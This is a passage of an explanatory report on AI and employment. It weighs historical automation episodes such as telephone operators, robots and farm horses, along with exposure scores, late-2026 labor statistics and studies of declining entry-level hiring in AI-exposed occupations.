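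The number of young operators in a city fell by 50% to 80% almost immediately. These estimates cover white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, who had filled most of these jobs. Operators had made up about 2% of this group's employment at any one time, but because turnover was high, the loss may have closed a way into work for as many as 10% to 15% of the women in the most affected cohorts.

National employment figures would have barely shown this. The telephone industry had about 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. But the share who were young, white, American-born women fell from 69% to 28%. Telephone companies were hiring far fewer beginners, even though the industry had more operators in 1940 than in 1920.

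Feigenbaum and Gross followed women who already worked as operators from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website to trace those who changed their surnames on marriage. Operators in cities that changed to dialing were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be operators at the next census. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women who still had jobs, the change made former operators about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

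Women who reached working age after the change did much better, and their employment rate was almost exactly what it would have been without it. Operator jobs fell by 1.5 percentage points as a share of young women's employment, while secretarial and typing jobs gained 0.5 points and restaurant jobs 0.8. Women in their early twenties tended to become secretaries, at similar pay, and teenagers were more likely to become waitresses, at lower pay.

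The estimate for overall employment is less precise than that summary suggests. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.8 percentage points to a rise of about 0.9, which includes the possibility that none of the lost jobs were replaced. That is unlikely, because secretarial and restaurant work both grew far more than they would have if young women had simply spread out across existing occupations. The wage evidence is weaker still. The census first recorded wages in 1940, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear decline but could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

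Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries or typists before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as the reinstatement effect, with employers finding new uses for workers who had become available. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. The replacement jobs did not come from cheaper telephone service, since AT&T usually raised its rates after installing the new equipment, and dialing saved each business telephone less than an hour and a half a year. The evidence for reinstatement is indirect because the census recorded occupations and industries but not tasks. There was also no similar pattern for waitresses.

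This recovery also depended on the state of the economy. In the cities where the Great Depression was most severe at the start, young women's employment fell after the change to dialing. Job losses also seem to have outweighed new jobs for young women in manufacturing cities, where employers mostly hired men and may have had less need for young women in offices.

The operator jobs never came back. Later cohorts adjusted within the ten years between censuses, but many of the women who had held the jobs were still worse off a decade later. A collapse in entry-level hiring is therefore compatible with ordinary automation, and it is more informative to look at where the people who would have been hired are working instead.

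### Industrial robots

Robots that weld, paint and assemble offer a more recent test. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They measured each area's exposure to robots by combining advances in robotics in each industry with the number of local people working in that industry. A simple count of local robots could mislead, since employers might buy robots because business is booming or workers are scarce. Detroit, with its car factories, was among the most exposed places.

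Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. US firms added almost exactly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. The areas most exposed to robots had followed a similar path to other areas before 1990, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the effect of robots was distinct from the effect of imports from China and Mexico.

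According to MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?*, each robot replaced about 6.6 jobs locally but 3.3 nationally, because cheaper goods benefited other industries and regions. The national figure depends more on a model of how these gains spread, because comparing regions can't detect a benefit that reaches all of them. MIT Sloan puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs, a small fraction of one percent of US employment.

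Studies of other countries have often found smaller losses or none. In Germany, growth in services made up for the manufacturing jobs that robots displaced. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024), in *Will robot replace workers?*, combined 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies, and 195 estimates of their effect on wages. After correcting for a bias toward publishing negative results, they found that both effects were close to zero. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2025), in *Robots and wages*, reached a similar conclusion about wages from 2,468 estimates in 55 papers. They found little publication bias overall, but found that researchers studying the United States tended to select negative results.

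This gives some reason to suspect that the US losses are overstated, but it doesn't show that they are zero, because an average across countries can hide differences between them. The average also combines studies of firms with studies of whole industries, which can find opposite effects from the same robots. Guarascio and colleagues cite French research in which firms that adopted robots added workers, while a 20% increase in robots across an industry reduced its employment by about 3.2%. The adopting firms had grown partly by taking business from firms without robots.

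*Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) used Dutch records covering 333,000 workers from 2009 to 2020 to examine who gained and who lost when firms adopted robots. Compared with similar firms, those that adopted robots produced about 15% more and employed 4% more people, and their labor share was about 5 percentage points lower. Competing firms employed fewer people. In the basic comparison, wages fell by 5.4% for workers whose tasks robots could do, such as routine manual workers, and rose by 3.4% for the rest. Part of this gap arose because firms with robots already employed people with different earning potential. Tracking the same individuals over time reduced the estimates to a 1% loss and a 1.5% gain.

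Rising pay for workers whose tasks machines can't do is as informative as the losses from automation, because general substitution would leave few human tasks whose value could rise. A falling labor share at firms that are adding workers, together with these pay gains, therefore looks like ordinary automation. This episode has not ended, as the United States went from 149 robots per 10,000 industrial workers in 2014 to 255 in 2020.

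### Occupational churn since 1880

Deming and colleagues use an index they call churn to judge whether the labor market as a whole is changing unusually fast, which studies of single technologies can't show. They sort US jobs into about 20 groups of occupations and add up how much each group's share of employment changed over a decade, counting losses and gains alike as positive. Between 2012 and 2022, for instance, sales jobs fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment, which adds 1.7 percentage points to churn, and business jobs rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4. Churn counts each shift twice, as a loss for one group and a gain for another, so a churn of 20 points means a net 10% of employment has moved between groups.

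The most turbulent period was 1940 to 1970. Farming's share of employment fell another 13 percentage points, transportation's fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railroads, and office and professional work grew rapidly. The years from 1880 to 1900 also had more churn than any decade of the computer era, but the 1890 census records were lost, so this figure covers twenty years instead of ten.

The mix of occupations changed least from 1990 to 2017. Deming and colleagues attribute this more to the huge changes of earlier decades than to stability in recent ones. By 1970 farming had so few workers left that further losses could no longer change the overall mix much, and although factory and clerical jobs continued to decline, neither produced a shift as large as the earlier ones. Yet the public worried intensely about automation during this period, and one famous study estimated that computers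 could soon take over nearly half of US jobs.

Churn was among the lowest on record between 2010 and 2019, but between 2010 and 2022 it was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Retail sales lost 850,000 jobs between 2013 and 2023, while the economy added more than 19 million. Some of the gains came directly from online shopping, as the number of people who stock shelves and fill orders rose from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million. Deming and colleagues suspect that technology partly explains the faster change, but the pandemic is an obvious alternative explanation. The 2010 to 2022 period also covers twelve years instead of the usual ten, which gives shares more time to move.

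Churn has two weaknesses as a signal of general substitution. First, it misses changes within occupations. In Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market?*, Summers points out that few people once used keyboards, whereas now almost everyone does and few people only type. Churn would register the decline of typists but not the typing that everyone else took on. The second weakness is more serious. Churn is calculated from each occupation's share of existing jobs, so it would be zero if every occupation lost half its workers. Low churn with falling employment would therefore be far more worrying than high churn with steady employment, which suggests that people are moving between kinds of work.

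### The comparison with horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared the future of human workers to that of farm horses. Tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the horses' role in production. This is the one well-known case that resembles general substitution. Once engines could pull and carry more cheaply, no new kind of work appeared that employed nearly as many horses as before.

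The decline of horses would have been hard to predict from their number or price. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, several times as many as in 1840, even though railroads had spread across the country. Trains replaced horses on long routes but created more work for them hauling goods to and from stations. The number kept rising until around the First World War, when it passed 25 million, and then fell to about 3 million by 1960. According to estimates by the US Department of Agriculture, the average value of a farm horse more than doubled between 1900 and 1910, to just over $100, partly because prices were recovering from a slump in the 1890s. By the mid-1920s it had fallen by more than a third.

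A horse breeder in 1910 would have learned more about future demand for horses from the cost of running a tractor than from the previous half-century of rising demand. This fits Restrepo's warning that a group's pay can hold up until machines take over its last task. It also shows why workers' successful adjustment to automation over decades is weak evidence about the effects of a machine that can do something earlier machines couldn't.

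The analogy between horses and workers fails in several ways. Horses mainly supplied muscle power, so a fairly narrow invention could replace them, but a machine would need a much wider range of abilities to replace people. Unlike horses, displaced workers can also learn new jobs, as a telephone operator could by learning to type. People also have savings, votes and money to spend, so they can own the machines that replace them, tax those machines or pay extra for a human teacher.

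The decline in the horse population is also a poor guide to how fast human employment might fall. When horses' work no longer covered the cost of their feed, owners bred fewer and sent many to slaughter, so the population fell with demand. Human workers would still be there after a similar fall in demand, which would appear as lower pay, shorter hours or unemployment. The comparison is useful because horses had no new tasks to move into.

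### Which signals have a precedent

| Signal | Largest precedent | Duration and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wages lag behind output | Britain, 1780–1840: output per worker up 46%, real wages up 12% | About 60 years; wages then caught up |
| Labor share falls | Britain: from about 60% to about 50% | Recovered by about 1900 |
| Entry-level hiring collapses | Young US telephone operators: down 50% to 80% in each city | Permanent in that job; later cohorts found other work |
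| A major occupation nearly disappears | US farming: from over 40% of workers to about 3% | About 90 years; other sectors grew |
| Work disappears across the economy, and no sector absorbs the workers | None | None |

The first four signals have all occurred under ordinary automation, so any of them alone has a likelihood ratio fairly close to 1. The US labor share has also fallen since 1947 without a general loss of work. The ratio would be higher if a signal went well beyond its precedent. For example, a 60% drop in entry-level hiring would be familiar in one occupation but not in most occupations at once. Faster change would also raise the ratio, because Britain's wages and American farming had generations to adjust.

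The last signal would be much stronger evidence. In 1964 President Johnson set up a commission on automation, which recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through the coming wave. The wave did not arrive, and Deming and colleagues note that a substantially larger share of the population works now than in 1964. But there have been only a handful of large episodes of automation, all involving technologies that left people with plenty to do, and they can't show that AI will do the same.

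A few years in which no sector absorbs displaced workers would not be conclusive evidence of general substitution either. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, machines that could only connect telephone calls displaced young women, and other jobs did not appear in time to absorb them. If a deep recession coincided with rapid adoption of AI, ordinary automation could look like general substitution until demand recovered.

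## Checking whether job losses stay within exposed occupations

When automatic dialing replaced telephone operators, offices and restaurants hired many of the young women who would otherwise have worked at switchboards. General substitution would also reduce demand for workers in the occupations that absorb displaced workers. To check for this, researchers need a way to decide which occupations are exposed to AI and a way to measure changes in all the others.

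### How researchers score exposure

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each of about 800 occupations. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and three coauthors rated these tasks by whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time they take. Eckhardt and Goldschlag describe the scale in *AI and Jobs*, a 2025 study from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. A task gets 1 if an LLM alone could save that much time, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks. If an LLM alone could halve the time for four of a job's ten tasks and would need extra software to do so for another four, the score is (4 + 0.5 × 4)/10, or 0.6. A high score shows only that AI could save time, which an employer might use to cut staff or to take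 on more work.

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "observed exposure", which combines these ratings with records of how people use its Claude models. A task counts if an LLM could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it at work often enough. It gets full weight when Claude does it alone and half weight when Claude assists a person. Anthropic averages these weights by the share of the job's time each task takes. If Claude does the tasks that fill 40% of a job's time and assists with another 20%, the job's observed exposure is 50%.

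The two measures can differ widely. In computer and mathematical occupations, Eloundou's ratings cover 94% of tasks, while Anthropic's measure covers only 33%. Approving prescription refills, for example, has Eloundou's top rating, but Anthropic found nobody using Claude for it. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, have no observed exposure. Observed exposure misses work that people do with other companies' models, and it relies on Eloundou's ratings from early 2023, when LLMs could do much less.

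Different workers count as exposed under other scores. Eckhardt and Goldschlag mainly use a score based on the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks, and genetic counselors and financial examiners are among the most exposed by that measure. Programmers and customer service representatives are at the top of Anthropic's list. When Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated their analysis with five scores, the broad results were similar, but with two of them, unemployment rose 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points more among the most exposed workers. Both of those scores came from asking an LLM to rate the tasks.

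The choice of score can reverse a result. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, sorted about 70 occupations by two scores. The first is based on what people successfully use Microsoft's Copilot for. Between 2019 and 2024, employment grew by 4% in the occupations with the highest scores and fell by 1.3% in those with the lowest. The second is a well-known 2017 estimate of which jobs computers could take over. On that score, employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in low-risk ones.

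These averages are also fragile, because the second set counts every occupation equally, however few people work in it. The number of fashion models grew by 131%, and leaving them out would double the average fall in high-risk occupations to about 6%.

### What a comparison between occupations can't detect

Many studies compare exposed with unexposed occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The comparison removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession. But it also removes any effect of AI that both groups share, and a shared effect would distinguish general substitution from ordinary automation.

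The Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale, avoids exposure scores by measuring how much the whole mix of occupations has changed. Its dissimilarity index is the percentage of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix, which is half of what Deming and colleagues' churn would be for the same occupations.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers: 50 in offices, 30 in care and 20 in building. The table shows three possible outcomes. The gap is the difference between the percentage change in office jobs and the percentage change in the other two occupations combined.

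| | Office | Care | Building | Total | Gap | Dissimilarity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | | |
| Other occupations absorb office workers | 45 | 33 | 22 | 100 | 20 points | 5.0% |
| Losses spread to other occupations | 40 | 27 | 18 | 85 | 10 points | 2.9% |
| All occupations lose equally | 40 | 24 | 16 | 80 | 0 | 0% |

In the first case, the office share falls by 5 percentage points while care gains 3 and building gains 2. The churn is therefore 10 points, and the index is half of that, or 5%. Both the gap and the index are at their highest here, even though nobody is out of work. Both shrink as the losses spread, and reach zero when a fifth of all jobs have disappeared. If AI caused all 15 job losses in the second case, a comparison between the groups would attribute only 5 to AI, because it assumes that something else caused the 10% fall in care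 and building.

Anthropic acknowledges this limit. If unemployment rose in parallel for all workers, its researchers would not attribute the rise to AI, since AI still leaves many tasks unaffected. That rule is sensible for ordinary automation, but it can't be used to test for general substitution because it assumes that none is happening.

The comparison can also mislead under ordinary automation. Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a firm with one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. If AI takes over a third of the skilled worker's tasks, the firm might give that person some of the others' work and dismiss one of them, who may have no exposure to AI.

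It therefore makes sense to look at employment in the absorbing occupations as well as at the gap. A recession would also reduce employment in both groups, so weakness in the absorbing occupations is most informative when economic output is growing.

### What the studies have found

*New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the Budget Lab researchers' summary of their results for Brookings, reports that the mix of occupations changed only marginally faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than in similar periods after computers and the internet came into use. The faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady, and unemployed people did not become more likely to have come from exposed jobs.

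The later Brookings review dates the computer period from 1984 and the internet period from 1996. It describes the pace of change over the latest three years as similar to that in both periods, with no acceleration since ChatGPT.

The Budget Lab's researchers accept that they could miss damage to a few small occupations, but they expect to detect a widespread collapse. As the example above shows, the index alone would detect a collapse only if it affected occupations unevenly. Their figures on unemployed people don't fully solve this problem, because the mix of exposure among the unemployed would also stay the same if everyone became equally likely to lose a job.

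Anthropic compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and among the 30% with none. It found no statistically detectable change in the gap since ChatGPT's release. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would easily pick up what Anthropic calls a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3% to 6%. If the most exposed tenth of workers all lost their jobs, unemployment in the exposed group would reach 43%, and the national rate would rise from 4% to 13%.

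Eckhardt and Goldschlag looked at several other ways in which AI might push people out of exposed work:

- Unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth.
- The most exposed workers were the least likely to have left the labor force a year later, and their rate of leaving had been roughly flat since 2022.
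- They changed occupation about as often as in mid-2022 and less often than before the pandemic.
- They were less likely to move to a less exposed occupation than in 2018.

The gap suggests that AI did not harm exposed workers. But the 0.94-point rise among the least exposed workers is consistent with weakness in the occupations that absorb displaced workers, and a study of exposed workers alone could easily miss it. AI is an unlikely cause here, because the least exposed workers include dancers and construction helpers, and AI could do very little of their work in those years. The least exposed workers also tend to have less education, and Eckhardt and Goldschlag warn that such differences could drive the trends.

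The Chicago Fed figures cover employment and pay but not unemployment, exits or moves between occupations. In the final year of the data, employment in the occupations where Copilot is most useful fell slightly, from a peak of 8.66 million in 2023 to 8.62 million in 2024, while employment in the occupations where it is least useful grew by 2.4%. A shift of this size in one year could have many causes, but both ordinary automation and cognitive-only substitution predict a shift in this direction.

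None of these studies found a broad loss of work. The clearest sign of damage is confined to early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, whose employment fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). We would expect this pattern from ordinary automation, but it counts against general substitution only to the extent that general substitution would have looked different this early.

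### Whether AI advances broadly or task by task

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways AI capability could spread across work. In crashing waves, AI takes over one narrow set of tasks after another, with models going from nearly always failing at a set to nearly always succeeding in a short time. In a rising tide, AI improves gradually at many kinds of tasks at once.

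To test how improvements in AI spread across tasks, Mertens and colleagues turned more than 6,000 O*NET tasks into about 12,000 realistic assignments and gave them to 41 language models. People with experience of the work graded the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, and 60% of answers reached it. The researchers then measured how success changes with the time a person would need for the task. If success drops steeply as tasks get longer, each improvement in AI will suddenly bring a new band of tasks within reach, whereas a gradual drop means that improvements will raise success across the board.

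Mertens and colleagues found that AI's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. A 60% success rate drops to about 53% when tasks take ten times as long. It would drop to about 34% with the much steeper slope that the AI evaluation group METR estimated from software and research tasks. Mertens and colleagues think the main reason for the difference may be that METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, whereas much ordinary work does not.

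Newer models also improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and across most fields of work. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Because the improvement was similar across most fields, it is harder to argue that displaced office workers will be safe in other office work. An analyst who moves into human resources, for instance, would take on tasks at which AI is improving about as quickly.

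These results apply only to work that consists at least partly of text. The highest success rate, 69%, was in installation, maintenance and repair, but it covers tasks such as writing a report on a broken boiler, not repairing the boiler. The assignments also supplied all the necessary information and required no more than 700 words. Real projects are messier, which probably helps explain why AI agents matched professionals on only 16% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. So the evidence for a rising tide fits cognitive-only substitution at least as well as general substitution.

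AI would probably become broadly capable years before it caused broad job losses. Most jobs combine several tasks, and employers can't replace a worker while AI fails at some of them. Suppose a job has five tasks and AI succeeds at each independently. If it succeeds at each task 70% of the time, it will get all five right only 17% of the time, but at 95% per task, that rises to 77%. A gradual improvement in capability could therefore have little effect on employment for a long time and then affect many occupations within a few years.

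If recent trends continue, Mertens and colleagues project that AI will succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most of the tasks they studied by 2030. In the five-task job, AI would then complete all five tasks successfully between 53% and 86% of the time. They consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. They also count work as successful if it is barely good enough.

Adoption adds a further delay, which varies by occupation. The Budget Lab's researchers note that software developers can start using AI easily, while law, finance and medicine face tighter rules and greater risks. Even an AI that could do all office work would displace people first where it was easiest to introduce. Early job losses would therefore be concentrated in a few occupations even under general substitution, which moves the likelihood ratio of that pattern toward 1. Concentrated losses would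 be better evidence for ordinary automation if they persisted for years after AI had become capable and cheap across most fields.

### Payrolls, unemployment and participation in late 2026

National totals don't depend on exposure scores, so in principle they can reveal losses common to all occupations, but they are easy to overinterpret. The fall of 6,000 in US payrolls in November 2026 is far too small to distinguish from no change or a modest gain. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), a monthly change must be about 122,000 to be statistically significant.

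The industry data don't suggest that job losses are spreading either. Professional and business services, which employ many people in exposed jobs, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that in November health care added 17,000 jobs and construction 8,000, while leisure and hospitality lost 31,000. One weak month in restaurants and hotels means little, but if in-person industries kept shrinking alongside office work for a year or more while output grew, that would be a serious sign of general substitution.

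The unemployment rate of 4.0% is limited evidence against displacement because it excludes people who have stopped looking for work. A person without a job counts as unemployed only if they are available for work and, normally, have looked for it in the past four weeks. When unemployed people stop looking, they leave the labor force (everyone who is working or unemployed), and the unemployment rate falls. Displacement could therefore lower the rate if enough people lost hope of finding another job.

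The labor force shrank by 178,000 in November 2026 and by about 1 million over the year. About 163.7 million people had jobs in both November 2025 and November 2026, so the number of unemployed people fell by about 1 million while employment stayed flat. Labor force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who are in the labor force, fell from 62.5% to 61.8%. If it had stayed at 62.5%, the labor force would have been about 1.9 million larger. If all of those people had been looking for work, the unemployment rate would have been about 5%.

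A fall in labor force participation has several possible explanations that don't involve AI, including aging. Suppose 80% of people under 65 participate and 20% of those over 65 do. If the older group grows from 22% to 23% of the population, overall participation falls from 66.8% to 66.2%, even though the rate within each group hasn't changed.

Low immigration matters more for interpreting the payroll figures. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), noted that employers had added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over three months. With net immigration near zero, this is enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising. Lichtenberg's *‘Welcome to the new zero’* (2026) reports that some economists think the necessary number may be close to zero.

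Part of the fall in participation may also be statistical. Participation was still 62.4% in December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and showed little net change between January and October 2026. Much of the drop therefore came at the turn of the year, when the Bureau updates the population estimates behind its survey. The survey is also imprecise. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) figures for the previous November, a one-year change in the labor force had to be roughly 1.1 million to be statistically significant, so the 2026 decline is at the edge of what the survey can detect.

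If AI were driving people out of work against their will, more people outside the labor force should say they want a job. About 6.0 million said so in October 2026, and 448,000 of them had stopped looking because they believed there was no work for them. Neither number had changed much from the month before. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over was 2.6%, well below the national rate.

The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs is a better measure than payrolls or unemployment. Few people of that age have retired, and the share doesn't fall merely because fewer immigrants arrive. Unlike the unemployment rate, it also reflects people without jobs who aren't looking for one. A long decline in this share during an economic expansion would be hard to attribute to demographics, though it wouldn't show that AI was the cause.

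### Following displaced workers

The most direct test is to see what happens to people after they lose their jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys displaced workers every other January. It focuses on people aged 20 and over who held a job for at least three years and lost it because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counted 3.3 million such workers from 2023 to 2025, 746,000 (about 29%) more than the previous survey counted for 2021 to 2023. In January 2026, 66.1% of them had jobs again. The rate was 61% in the weak labor market of January 2014 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Sixty-one percent of workers displaced in 2011–2013 were reemployed in January 2014*, 2014) and 70% in the strong labor market of January 2020 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Seventy percent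 of workers displaced from 2017 to 2019 were reemployed*, 2020).

So more people were losing established jobs, but they were finding work elsewhere in the economy at a normal rate. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), 17.0% of the displaced men and 14.3% of the displaced women had left the labor force, little different from two years earlier. These figures are better evidence for ordinary automation than a low unemployment rate is, because they track the people who would have no other jobs to move to under general substitution. But they cover displacement from every cause, and a modest number of people displaced by AI could do much worse without noticeably changing the average.

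Re-employment rates depend partly on when people lost their jobs. Someone who lost a job in January 2023 had three years to find another before the survey, while someone who lost one in December 2025 had about a month. If layoffs surged late in the period, the rate would fall even if people were finding work as quickly as before. The survey's main figures also exclude people who had held their jobs for less than three years, a group that includes most early-career workers.

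A better test would group workers by how exposed their lost job was to AI and measure how many have work again after a fixed time, such as a year. It would also record what kind of work they found and whether they still had it a year later. It should compare the results with those from earlier years with similar unemployment, since a recession makes it harder for everyone to find work.

| | Ordinary automation | Cognitive-only substitution | General substitution |
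|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced office workers who find work within a year | Near past rates | Fewer at first; more if physical work expands | Far fewer, unless they accept much lower pay |
| Where they find it | In both office and physical work | Mostly in physical or in-person work | In no kind of work that is reliably growing |
| Displaced physical workers who find work within a year | Near past rates | Near past rates, until competition from office workers grows | Far fewer, unless they accept much lower pay |
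| Whether the new jobs last | Mostly | Mostly in physical work | Often not, as machines take over those tasks too |

Office workers would struggle under both cognitive-only and general substitution, so what happens to electricians, cooks and care workers who lose their jobs is more informative. If they kept finding similar work while former office workers struggled, a large part of the economy would still need human workers. Repeated displacement would suggest general substitution, but surveys can miss it. A bookkeeper who retrains as a medical receptionist and loses that job to AI within two years counts as re-employed in one survey and may have held the new job too briefly to count as a long-tenured displaced worker in the next.

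No single federal source is suited to this test. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, explains that the Census Bureau can use quarterly wage records to follow workers between employers, with a delay of four to six months. Those records include each worker's industry but not occupation, so they can't show whether a hospital's new employee is a nurse or a billing clerk. A growing number of states now collect job titles with their wage records. Linking those titles to exposure scores would let researchers run the test several times a year, whereas the next national survey of displaced workers isn't due until January 2028.

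## Reading entry-level hiring

Surveys of displaced workers leave out people who never got a first job, but beginners are the workers an employer can most easily do without. A firm that dismisses an experienced bookkeeper loses her knowledge of its customers and may owe her severance pay. Leaving a junior post vacant avoids both. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) point out that firms may therefore respond to new technology by cutting hiring before they lay anyone off.

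Junior work may also be easier to hand over to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) distinguish codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, gained through practice. A new accountant knows the rules for writing down the value of a delivery van, while an experienced one also knows which client's mileage records to doubt. Language models learn from text, so they are probably a better substitute for codified knowledge than for tacit knowledge, and codified knowledge is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Entry-level employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, but the difference isn't statistically significant after accounting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

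Firms also hire beginners for what they will be worth later. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, model the value of a junior worker to a firm as

V = (n − w + λS) / (r + λ + q)

Here n is what the junior produces in a year minus the cost of senior colleagues' supervision time, and w is the junior's pay. Juniors become seniors at a yearly rate of λ, and a senior is worth S to the firm. The discount rate is r, and juniors leave at rate q. Recruiting gets more expensive the more people a firm hires at once, so in the model firms hire juniors in proportion to V.

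With invented figures of n = $50,000, w = $55,000, λ = 0.25, S = $100,000, r = 0.05 and q = 0.2, a junior's value to the firm, V, is $40,000, even though they cost more than they produce at first. If AI takes over enough junior work to lower n to $40,000, V falls to $20,000 and hiring halves. If the firm instead expects AI to halve the value of a senior, V falls to $15,000, even if AI can't yet do any of the junior's work. If working from home slows learning so that λ falls to 0.15, V falls to $25,000 without any AI. Junior hiring is sensitive to all of these changes, so it is an early but ambiguous signal.

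### The Canaries study

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. Their main sample covers full-time workers at firms that were in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people at a time. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compare how employment has changed in each since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They report six facts:

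- Employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread displacement.
- Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
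- The gap has widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.
- It comes from reduced hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure.
- The losses are mainly in occupations where people have Claude do tasks outright. Where people mostly use it to help them work, employment is flat or rising.
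- Base pay has changed little by comparison, though the data exclude bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

The study's headline number went from 13% in August 2025 to 16% in November and 19% in August 2026, but the last figure measures something different. The first two come from comparisons within firms. The November draft of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) compared changes in young workers' employment in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month. If a firm lost a big customer and cut all its staff by a tenth, this comparison would not mistake the cut for an effect of AI. The 19% comes from a simpler comparison across all firms in the sample, which does not adjust for such firm-wide changes.

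The simpler gap grew, but the evidence within firms weakened. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their August 2025 sample rules to the latest data, the within-firm gap for the most exposed fifth of occupations was about 5%, down from 11%, and no longer statistically significant. For the next most exposed fifth, it was about 12%, up from 10%. Looser sample rules give gaps of about 7% and 11%, both statistically significant. They had also improved how they match job titles to occupations and fill in missing titles, and the within-firm estimates were sensitive to these changes. Part of the 19% gap may therefore reflect weak hiring at firms that employ many young people in exposed jobs, which AI or anything else affecting those firms could have caused.

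The gap is also larger in the ADP data than nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample. In the Census Bureau's large American Community Survey, the difference was about 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, but those industries make up a much larger share of young workers' jobs in the ADP sample than in the country. So a sharp slowdown in those industries looks real, but the 19% isn't a reliable estimate for all young Americans.

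The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses the same payroll data for a public dashboard. According to its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), employment of 22-to-25-year-olds shrank by 3.8% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations between November 2022 and April 2026, and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth. Employment of workers of all ages grew in both groups, by 1.1% a year in the most exposed and 2.0% in the least exposed. Early-career workers held only 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, so large changes in their employment barely affect the total.

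The dashboard follows about 25,000 firms that stayed with ADP for five years, so it leaves out new firms, firms that closed and firms that changed payroll provider. If graduates who would once have joined a bank were joining start-ups instead, the dashboard would record the bank's smaller intake but not the new jobs. The full study's results are similar when firms can enter and leave the sample, but this only partly eases the concern because ADP's customers are mostly larger firms.

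### Do firms that use AI hire fewer beginners?

If AI is holding back entry-level hiring, one might expect that hiring to fall most at firms that use AI. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger tested this with US résumés and job advertisements. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, junior employment fell sharply at adopters compared with other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. The decline came from slower hiring, not from dismissals or promotions. Firms also removed tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for junior jobs.

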